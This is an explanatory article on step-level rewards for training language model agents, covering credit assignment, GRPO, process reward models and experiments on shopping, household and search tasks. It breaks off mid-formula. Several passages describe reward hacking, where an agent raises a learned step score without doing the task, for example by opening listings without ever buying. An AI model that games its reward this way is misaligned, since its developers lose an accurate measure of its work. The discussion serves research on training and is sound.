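# Step-level rewards for training language model agents: credit assignment, reward hacking and data quality

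## How language model agents are trained and what a step reward is

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting in an environment over several steps. At each step it takes an action, such as searching, clicking, running code or calling other software, and sees the result before choosing the next action. Developers often improve such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. This reward usually comes once, at the end, and is called an outcome reward because it depends on whether the whole task succeeded. A step reward is a score for a single step, and much of the literature calls this a process reward.

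Step rewards are most appealing for long tasks. If an agent takes fifty actions and fails, a single score at the end gives little information about which action went wrong. But step rewards require a way to score each step, and a model trained on faulty scores learns their faults.

### A shopping task

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests. One request is for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. The site has a search page, results pages, product pages, and pages with further details about a product. On the search page the agent types a query, and on the other pages it clicks buttons such as a product title, a size, "Back to Search" or "Buy". Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt.

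A human shopper took eight steps to buy the shades: they searched for the full description, opened a listing, went back, searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened another listing, picked the size, picked white, and bought the item. An agent that Yao and colleagues trained took three steps: it searched, opened a listing, and bought the item. The human's purchase scored 1.0 and the agent's scored 0.2.

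A step consists of the agent's reasoning (if it writes any), its action, and the page that comes back. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. A rollout is one sampled attempt, or a sampled continuation from some step to the end. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

WebShop computes its outcome reward from the product that the agent buys:

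r = r_type × (matched attributes + matched options + price point) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

Attributes are properties such as "easy to install", and options are choices such as size and colour. The price scores 1 if the product costs no more than the shopper's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type is low when the product is the wrong kind of thing. If a request has one attribute, two options and a price limit, an agent that buys shades with the right attribute and price but never selects a size or colour matches two of the four items and gets 0.5. Yao and colleagues count an attempt as a success only when r = 1. Their best agent, which used the small language models of 2022, succeeded on 29% of the test requests, and expert human shoppers succeeded on 59%. A fixed rule that searches for the exact request and buys the first result succeeded on 9.6%.

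Reinforcement learning describes this as a decision process. At turn t the environment is in some state, the agent receives an observation (the text of the current page) and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The observation doesn't include everything about the environment's state. For example, WebShop's attribute labels enter the reward formula but never appear on the page as labels, so the agent has to infer them from product descriptions. The agent does have the history of its observations and actions. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses that history as the state, and s has the same meaning in the formulas below. The policy is π(a | s), the probability of action a given history s.

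An action is text that the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model therefore decides both which action to take at each turn and which token to write next within that action, as Choudhury points out. Training ultimately changes the probabilities of tokens, but the question of which step deserved the reward applies to whole turns.

### From a final score to a change in the model

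The basic method is the policy gradient. The trainer samples some attempts, then adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable. In its simplest form, known as REINFORCE, the update follows the direction

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

Here J is the average reward that training is meant to raise, τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its final reward, and E is the average over sampled trajectories. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the model's parameters that makes action aₜ more probable. Multiplying it by R(τ) makes the change larger for trajectories with higher final rewards.

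With rewards between 0 and 1, this formula never pushes an action down directly. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, the reward one would expect anyway, so that better-than-expected attempts push their actions up and worse ones push them down. The ideal comparison uses two quantities:

- V(s), the value of a state: the expected final reward if the agent carries on from s with its current policy.
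- Q(s, a), the value of an action: the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in s and then carries on.

The advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the agent is on the page for the right shades and has not yet picked a size. Picking the correct size leads to an average final reward of 0.7, and clicking "Buy" at once leads to 0.2. If the policy picks the correct size 60% of the time and buys at once 40% of the time, then V = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Picking the correct size therefore has an advantage of +0.2, and buying at once has an advantage of −0.3.

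Nobody knows V and Q exactly, so every method must estimate them. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm in earlier language model training, trains a second network to predict V. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes such networks as notoriously hard to train because they must predict V reliably for texts thousands of tokens long.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a way to do without one, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets it out, the trainer samples a group of G attempts at the same task and compares them with one another:

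Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in every step of the attempt receives the same advantage. For example, a group might contain four attempts at buying the shades, each with a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. The first follows the human shopper's route, the third resembles the trained agent's, and the other two are invented for this example.

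| Attempt | Steps | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search full description, open wrong listing, go back, search "66 x 66 blackout shades", open right listing, pick size, pick white, buy | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Search "66 x 66 blackout shades", open right listing, pick size, buy | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Search full description, open wrong listing, buy | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Search "66 x 66 blackout shades", open right listing, pick size, pick grey, buy | 0 | −0.58 |

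The group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. In attempt 1, the click that returned from the wrong listing gets the same +1.73 as the click on the correct size. Attempts 2 and 4 were nearly right, but GRPO makes all their steps less likely, including the good query and the correct size. The good query's total over the group, ignoring differences in context, is 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.57. Going back from the wrong listing happened only in the successful attempt, so its total is 1.73, about three times as much.

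These accidents tend to cancel out over many groups of attempts. A useful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so on average training makes that step more likely, which is why the method works. However, it requires many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 solutions for each mathematics problem, which is practical for a page of algebra but much less practical for an agent that has to load a web page at every step.

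If all attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives no training signal for that group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt has the same result. For example, a lone success gets +1.73 in a group of four attempts and +7.9 in a group of 64. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in Zhang's survey, leave out the division.

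### Credit assignment and step rewards

Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the final outcome. The problem has had that name since Minsky described it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He observed that a chess game ends in a clear win or loss, but a program learning from that result must divide the credit among the many decisions behind it. The problem is still active, and Zhang counts 56 methods for language models alone between January 2024 and July 2026.

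WebShop is an early example of how an end-of-task reward can change an agent's behavior. Yao and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate human shoppers, then continued with reinforcement learning on the final score. The average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9, and complete successes fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent also learned to buy sooner, with trajectories shrinking from 9.4 steps to 4.8. Yao and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. Poor credit assignment for the option-picking steps could also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

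A step reward is a score for a single step of an agent's trajectory, produced by a process reward model (PRM). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an outcome reward model as r = R(p, τ), which scores the whole trajectory τ for task p. It defines a PRM as rᵢ = R(p, τ₁:ᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), which scores step i given the task and the steps before it. For example, a PRM for shopping might give 0.8 to the query "66 x 66 blackout shades" and 0.1 to clicking "Buy" before choosing a size.

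PRMs differ in what their scores mean. Liu and colleagues distinguish scores for correctness, which rate whether a step was sound in itself, from scores for value, which rate how likely the agent is to succeed from there. For example, opening a listing to check its sizes is a sound step, but it brings the agent no closer to a purchase if the right size is missing. Choudhury uses the value meaning and defines the PRM as the function Q. A harmful step can still have a high Q. If an easy task has a 0.9 chance of success before a step (V = 0.9) and a 0.8 chance after it, the step scores 0.8, and only the advantage, Q − V = −0.1, shows that it did harm.

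Many reward models learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two steps, or two whole trajectories, and a label for the better one. On the page of the right shades, "pick 66 x 66" against "buy now" would be such a pair, with the first as the winner. To turn pairs into numbers, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in this form:

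P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If picking the size has a reward of 2 and buying at once has a reward of 0, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers picking the size is 88%. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The fitted rewards therefore rank the options within one situation but have no natural zero.

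Rafailov and colleagues showed that a trainer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, adjusts the policy itself to minimise

−log σ( β log [π(winner | s) / π_ref(winner | s)] − β log [π(loser | s) / π_ref(loser | s)] )

where π_ref is a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from the start of this training, and β sets how strongly the objective holds the policy near it. On the shopping pair, DPO makes picking the size more probable relative to buying at once than it was in the reference model. The term β log(π / π_ref) takes the place of r in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the trained model contains a reward function of its own. For a single step, that log-ratio is an implicit step reward.

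All learned rewards are open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. If a PRM gives points for opening relevant listings, an agent can keep opening them without ever buying anything. *VeriGate* (2026) traces the problem to systematic flaws in the PRM, which is itself a model trained on imperfect data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers had moved to automatic checks of the final answer partly because learned reward models were easy to game, and that a learned PRM brings that weakness back at the level of steps.

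### Beginnings in mathematics

Researchers first compared step and outcome supervision on school arithmetic. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, they checked only the final number. For process supervision, they had the model imitate written solutions and asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake. The annotation produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

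Outcome and process supervision led to similar error rates on final answers. The rates were 23.5% and 22.3% without a reward model, and 16.6% and 14.8% with one. The reasoning differed more. When reinforcement learning rewarded the final answer directly, at least 12.4% of the solutions with a correct answer still contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object. Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final-answer labels gave scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with its own training labels. Using it as the reward reduced the rate of flawed reasoning to 5.5%.

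*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with models based on GPT-4 and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then used the PRM to choose the best of many finished solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, and the PRM beat an outcome reward model for every number of candidates they tried. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

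The two reward models were trained on different data, which made the comparison less clear. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and process supervision again did better. They deliberately did not train the model that writes the solutions against the PRM. Training is a harder test of a PRM than choosing from a fixed set of solutions, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates. *DeepSeekMath* did train against step scores. In its process version of GRPO, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version beat the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks.

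### What changes with agents

A click is usually harder to judge than a line of algebra, which a reader can check on the spot. Whether opening a listing was a good move depends on what the listing contains and what the agent does afterwards, so, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes, a developer has to estimate an action's value from how attempts eventually turn out. For a proof, it is reasonable to label everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did, or to stop supervising at the first incorrect step, as Lightman and colleagues did. But an agent can often recover from a mistake, as when the human shopper opened the wrong listing, went back and still bought the right shades.

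In mathematics, the next state is just the text so far plus one more line. Choudhury contrasts this with agents, whose actions have uncertain effects in an environment they do not control. A live shop, for example, can sell out of an item or reorder its results between two attempts. WebShop is an exception because its search engine and page changes are deterministic, so the same clicks always lead to the same pages. Methods that need to replay an attempt from the middle are therefore easier to use there than on a real site.

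Steps are also hard to judge because the agent can't see the full state of its environment. It acts on what it has seen so far, so a step that looks wasteful in hindsight may have been the best choice at the time.

Agents are harder to train on longer tasks. Zhang puts typical agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns; in one set-up for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang estimates that in a 100-turn task with a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. That figure comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, but it is uncontroversial that the signal weakens as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that in both training and evaluation, a single final score becomes less informative as tasks grow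 longer, and researchers respond by constructing signals for the steps in between.

Experiments on step rewards for agents often use ALFWorld alongside WebShop. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) turned household tasks from a robotics benchmark into text games. A game might begin with a description of a living room and an instruction to put a pillow in an armchair (*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, 2026). The agent answers with commands such as "go to", "open", "take" or "heat". The six types of task are placing an object somewhere, placing two objects, examining an object under a light, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The original release has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. Later papers give slightly different counts. Choudhury, for example,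 lists 3,257 training games and allows the agent 30 actions per task.

An agent in ALFWorld spends much of the game looking for things. It sees only its present location and the effect of its last command, and a failed command returns only "Nothing happens". An agent that opens an empty drawer while looking for a mug has ruled out one place, and a good step reward would have to reflect that. Shridhar and colleagues also report a measure of partial success. "Put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions: something has been heated, a potato is on the countertop, and that potato is hot. An agent that puts down a cold potato meets one of the three. Like WebShop's formula, this check needs no human judge, so researchers can compare an agent's step rewards with what it achieved.

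## Deciding whether a task needs step rewards

A developer who has an automatic check on the final result should first find out whether that check is enough to train the agent. Outcome rewards take little work to set up, and a good check is harder to game than a learned score for every step. But an outcome reward only helps when some attempts at a task do better than others, and a developer can measure how often that happens before building anything.

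### Counting the groups that give no signal

GRPO changes nothing in the model when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is uniform is

P(uniform) = (1 − p)^G + p^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G, and the chance that all succeed is p^G. With groups of eight and a success rate of 5%, every attempt fails in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). At a success rate of 50%, the attempts all fail or all succeed in about 0.8% of groups.

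| Success rate on the task | Uniform groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

The figures for a 95% success rate match those for 5%, but a model that nearly always succeeds needs harder tasks rather than step rewards.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with the average success rate over a whole training set can be misleading. If the model succeeds 5% of the time on half the tasks and 95% on the other half, its average is 50%, but 66% of its groups are uniform. It is safer to run the model eight times on each of a few hundred training tasks and count the all-failed and all-successful groups separately.

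A task that produces many all-failed groups may still not need step rewards, because the trainer can discard uniform groups and sample new ones. At a 5% success rate, it takes about three groups, or 24 attempts, to get a useful one. At 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts. That may be acceptable for an agent that answers a question after two searches, but it takes a lot of compute for one that spends an hour repairing software. The developer can also start with easier tasks, or give partial credit at the end, as WebShop does. Partial credit distinguishes between failed attempts, but it can rise without any increase in complete successes.

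When every attempt in a group fails, step rewards help only if they distinguish between the failures. A rule that rewards a search for finding the right document can do this, but a step score based on the final results of further attempts can't if those attempts all fail too.

The count also says nothing about mixed groups, in which GRPO still gives useful and irrelevant steps of an attempt the same credit.

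### Comparisons on search agents

Several direct comparisons of outcome and step rewards use agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia or a similar collection. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one such agent, ReasonRAG, which writes search queries, picks out evidence from the retrieved documents, and then answers.

To get step rewards, they had GPT-4o work through questions in a tree search, which tries several possible next steps and explores the promising ones further. They scored each step by completing the attempt k times from that point:

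Q = (1/k) Σᵢ vᵢ × α^(nᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the correctness of the final answer in completion i, from 0 to 1, and nᵢ is the number of steps in that completion. The factor α is at most 1 and penalises long completions. With α = 0.9, for example, a correct answer counts as 0.73 after three steps and 0.53 after six. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into 13,289 preference pairs from 4,603 questions, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.01. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

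The results below are averages over five sets of questions. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer. Search-R1 is an earlier search agent trained on final answers alone.

| Training | Questions used | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0 |
| Imitating the preferred steps | about 5,000 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 |
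| Outcome reward (Search-R1) | 90,000 | 32.8 |
| Step preferences (ReasonRAG) | about 5,000 | 34.4 |

With 5,000 questions, step preferences beat the outcome reward by 13 points, but the gap shrank to 2.4 points when the outcome reward had 10,000 questions. Most of the advantage came from needing fewer questions, so a developer with plenty of questions would gain much less.

ReasonRAG and the outcome-trained agents also differ in more than their rewards. ReasonRAG learned from steps written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the outcome-trained agents had no such help. Access to good examples doesn't explain the whole result, because imitating the preferred steps gained only 1.9 points. The outcome-trained agents also learned from their own fresh attempts, while ReasonRAG learned from a fixed dataset. The figure of 5,000 includes only questions and leaves out the many completions that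 GPT-4o produced to score the steps. The experiment therefore shows that step preferences can reduce the number of training questions needed, but not that they reduce computation overall.

Task length also mattered. On PopQA, whose questions need a single lookup, ReasonRAG and Search-R1 improved at about the same speed per hour of training. ReasonRAG did better than Search-R1 on questions that require combining several documents.

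Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, kept more of the set-up the same. Their agent, also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, searched once and then answered. Besides rewarding a correct answer, they could reward a working search call and search results that contained the answer. They trained three versions with GRPO:

- With only the outcome reward, the agent ended with an exact match of 0. It had stopped using the search tool.
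- With all the rewards added together at the end of the attempt, it reached 0.33.
- With a separate advantage for each turn, it reached 0.50.

An instruction-tuned version of the model scored 0.16 without this training, so the outcome-only run had collapsed and is weak evidence of what outcome training can achieve when it works. The comparison between 0.33 and 0.50 is more useful because both versions received rewards for searching but differed in which turn got the credit.

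This version of GRPO samples G actions at every turn except the last, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns. Two turns need no more attempts than ordinary GRPO, but five turns with G = 8 would need 8⁴ = 4,096 per task. Wei and colleagues therefore used PPO for agents with up to four turns, with a 120-billion-parameter language model judging each turn. Average exact match over seven datasets rose from 0.432 with the outcome reward to 0.447 with turn rewards. The share of correctly formatted output also rose, from 0.895 to 0.999. This may explain some of the gain in accuracy, since formatting mistakes can stop the checker from recognising a right answer. A simple format check might have achieved part of the gain without a judge.

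### Where step-level training lost

Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each attempt into separate one-turn training examples. With this method, turn rewards did worse than the outcome reward (0.293 against 0.335). The agents often earned high rewards for intermediate turns but low ones for the answer, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the model optimising each turn at the expense of the whole task.

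*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of defeats. It compares ordinary GRPO with GiGPO, which adds step-level credit by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. It also tests PPO, whose value network gives different steps different advantages. All three can learn from the final result alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight tries.

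| Task | Turn limit | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 70 | 78.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 24 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (writing code) | 10 | 66.5 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (querying a database) | 10 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 45.0 |

With the larger model, GiGPO did worse than GRPO on all four tasks. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it did better on FrozenLake and BFCL and slightly worse on the other two. With both model sizes, PPO beat GRPO on the two tasks with the highest turn limits and did worse on the two ten-turn tasks. The PPO results fit the idea that finer credit assignment helps more on longer tasks, but four tasks are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between them.

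FrozenLake is simple enough for researchers to calculate the exact value of every move. When Zhu and colleagues used those values as step rewards, the agent performed more steadily across turn limits, especially tight ones. On BFCL, where no one can calculate exact values, GiGPO and PPO were about as weak as GRPO under tight limits. Accurate step rewards can help, but for most real tasks we can only estimate them.

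Zhu and colleagues got a more dependable improvement without changing the reward. They varied the turn limit during training, from 10% to 100% of the full limit, and told the agent how many turns it had left. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this raised the average score over all tasks and turn limits from 45.5 to 50.6. A developer whose agent wastes steps could try this before building a step reward.

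### How fair the comparisons are

The main omission from these results is the computation used by a judge or a tree search, which could have gone into more attempts with the plain outcome reward. Of the 42 papers Zhang checked in full for the credit assignment survey, 40 compared their method with one that gives credit to whole attempts. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between the two methods. Another 21 matched them partly, and the question did not apply to the other two. Ten papers repeated the training to see how much results varied by chance, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

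Zhang also found no paper that systematically settles whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more attempts or for finer credit assignment. Zhang guesses that finer credit assignment becomes better as tasks get longer. Until someone tests this, a developer should include a third run in any trial, which uses only the outcome reward and makes extra attempts with the computation that step rewards would have needed.

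### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process rewards

The best-known decision against step rewards came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its 2025 report on the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the added resources and complexity.

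These reasons don't all apply equally to agents. Steps are easy to define because each turn ends when the environment replies. Judging a step is usually harder than in mathematics, though some environments offer simple checks, such as whether a search returned the right document or a program passed more tests. Reward hacking remains a problem wherever a learned model produces the score. DeepSeek also worked on mathematics and code, where it could check answers automatically and generate many attempts without waiting for a website or another program to respond.

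### What final results can teach in principle

There is also a theoretical case for outcome rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts, each with only a total score. The learner looks for the step-reward function whose sums come closest to those totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for any new policy π satisfies

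|J_fit(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average reward, and J_fit(π) is its average under the fitted step rewards. H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the dataset, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The sign ≲ omits a constant. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π reaches a pair to how often the policy that collected the data did. If π picks the right size in 60% of its attempts and the data-collecting policy did so in 6%, C is at least 10.

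This works even though errors in the step rewards can cancel. A fitted function might overrate one click by 0.3, underrate a later one by 0.3, and still get the total right. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same states. Once the agent is on a given page, what it does next doesn't depend on how it got there, so the dataset combines many beginnings with many endings. Errors that cancel in one combination show up in another, unless they cancel in every combination, in which case they do little harm because they also cancel under the new policy.

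Agents meet the theorem's conditions only in part:

- **Shared states.** The state must contain everything that affects what happens next. In WebShop, the request, the current page and the selected options are nearly enough, and many attempts visit the same pages. In ALFWorld, the agent can't see where most objects are, so it has to rely on its history. Using the full history as the state meets the condition, but then attempts rarely share a state after the first few steps.
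- **Coverage.** Jia and colleagues note that when the state contains the whole text so far, C essentially becomes a ratio between whole trajectories. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action along some route. The ratio is 2 after one step, 1,024 after ten and more than 10¹⁵ after fifty, and the data required grows in proportion. If the old policy never took a necessary action, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent that always fails may well be in this position.
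- **A suitable reward function.** The true step-reward function must be among the candidates. For a pass-or-fail task, one such function gives zero until the last step and the final result there, but the learner can recognise success only if the state shows it.
- **Fixed data.** The attempts must be independent and come from one policy. GRPO changes its policy throughout training.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) addressed the last condition with an algorithm that explores as it learns from outcomes. It has a similar guarantee under further assumptions. They also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With step rewards, known algorithms need a number that grows roughly as d². So the near-equality in the first theorem doesn't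 extend to every problem in which an agent must explore.

Even when all the conditions hold, a polynomial amount of data can be large. To keep the error bound constant, n must grow as H³, so a task with ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as many attempts. This is an upper limit, and real tasks may need far fewer. The theorem also concerns a learner that fits step rewards to totals, which GRPO doesn't do. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. If they are right, developers should try to make better use of final results before paying for step labels.

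### Unreliable checks and costly mistakes

All of this assumes the outcome check is right. Its errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose a check passes every real success and also 2% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 2% of its passes are false. If it succeeds 2% of the time, about half of its passes are false, and training reinforces those failures as strongly as the real successes. Step rewards estimated from the same check are affected by the same errors, so the developer should repair the check first. If that isn't possible, step scores need an independent source, such as human labels or separate tests.

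The consequences of a wrong step can justify step rewards even when the agent's success rate looks good. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, outcome-only training made Qwen3-4B better at recovering from mistakes but not at avoiding them. They put the model from before and after training in the same situations. The trained model chose a better action than the original in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake, but these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. Over the course of training on the coding task, the average final reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

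Step rewards are more useful when an agent can take actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, than when it can reverse a bad edit. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a wrongly pushed box can get permanently stuck, Wei and colleagues found that PPO with turn rewards solved more puzzles than any of the outcome-only or merged-reward versions. Their puzzles allowed at most three turns, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks. Rewards make harmful actions less likely but don't rule them out, so an agent with access to real accounts also needs restricted permissions or human approval.

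The table below gives a first decision based on these considerations. The 10% and 90% limits on success rate come from the formula for groups of eight. Between those limits, more than half of the groups contain both successes and failures. The length limits are rougher because few of the experiments cover long tasks.

| What to check | Start with the outcome reward alone | Test step rewards as well |
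|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each task | Between 10% and 90% on most tasks | Below 10% on many tasks, even after adding easier tasks or more attempts |
| Length of task | A few turns, with cheap attempts | Dozens of turns, or slow and expensive attempts |
| Reliability of the outcome check | Passes are nearly always real successes | The check misses important faults, and an independent source can score the steps |
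| Cost of a wrong step | The agent can undo it | The agent can't undo it; add permissions or approval too |

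## Estimating a step's contribution from final outcomes

A developer who can only check the final result can still score single steps, by comparing how attempts end after different actions. This method needs no human labels or model that judges steps, but it does require enough attempts to separate the effect of an action from luck.

### The direct experiment

The most direct way to measure a step's effect is to return to the moment before it, take a different action, and let the agent finish the task from both. Zhang defines the effect as

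Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a′) | same state before the step ]

R(a) is the final reward after the agent's action, and R(a′) is the final reward after an alternative. Zhang proves that the average of R(a) − R(a′) over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ if both branches start from the same restored state and then use the same policy, turn limit and outcome check. Δ depends on the alternative. In the earlier shopping example, picking the correct size has an effect of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 compared with buying at once. If the trainer draws the alternative from the agent's own policy, the effect equals the advantage, 0.2.

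Restoring the state requires restoring the environment as well as the model's text, because the text alone doesn't bring back a sold-out item or a file the agent has deleted. Even with an exact copy of the environment, the model samples its later actions at random, so Zhang advises running identical branches several times to see how much their results differ.

They can differ a lot. Suppose one action leads to success in 5 of 8 rollouts and another in 3 of 8. The success rates differ by 0.25, and the standard error of that difference is

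√(0.625 × 0.375 / 8 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.24

The gap between the two actions' success rates is about one standard error. Two actions that both succeed half the time would produce a gap at least this large in about 45% of comparisons with the same number of rollouts. If the true rates are 55% and 45%, the worse action comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. For that true gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05. With success rates near one half, 2 × 0.25 / n = 0.05², so the trainer needs n = 200 rollouts for each action.

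Few developers have enough compute to do this at every step. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampling N − 1 extra continuations from every state in a group of N attempts takes on the order of N²T rollouts, where T is the number of steps in each attempt. With eight attempts of 30 steps, that is 1,680 extra rollouts for one task, and the estimate for each action would still be noisy.

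### What logs can leave undetermined

Reusing old logs takes less compute than generating new rollouts, but the logs may not reveal whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang demonstrates this with an example in which an agent presses button A when a coin lands heads and button B when it lands tails, and every attempt succeeds. The log records the button and the result but not the coin.

If A always works and B works only on tails, pressing A every time would always succeed and pressing B every time would succeed half the time, so A has an effect of +½ compared with B. If instead B always works and A works only on heads, A has an effect of −½. When A is pressed on heads and B on tails, both cases produce the same log, with A in half the attempts, B in the other half, and no failures. Collecting more of this data doesn't help distinguish them.

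The coin stands for anything missing from the log that influences both the choice and the result, such as an image on the page or a human demonstrator's knowledge of the site. This is less of a problem with an agent's own training attempts if the log contains everything the model read, because the model's choice then depends only on that text and on random sampling. Both actions must also occur in the same situation to be compared.

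### Averaging over repeated attempts

Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, estimates the value of an action from the attempts in which the agent took that action in the same situation. It has three stages, which the trainer repeats.

First, the current policy tries each task several times. For every pair of a history s and an action a, the trainer averages the rewards that followed:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ γ^(k−t) rᵢₖ

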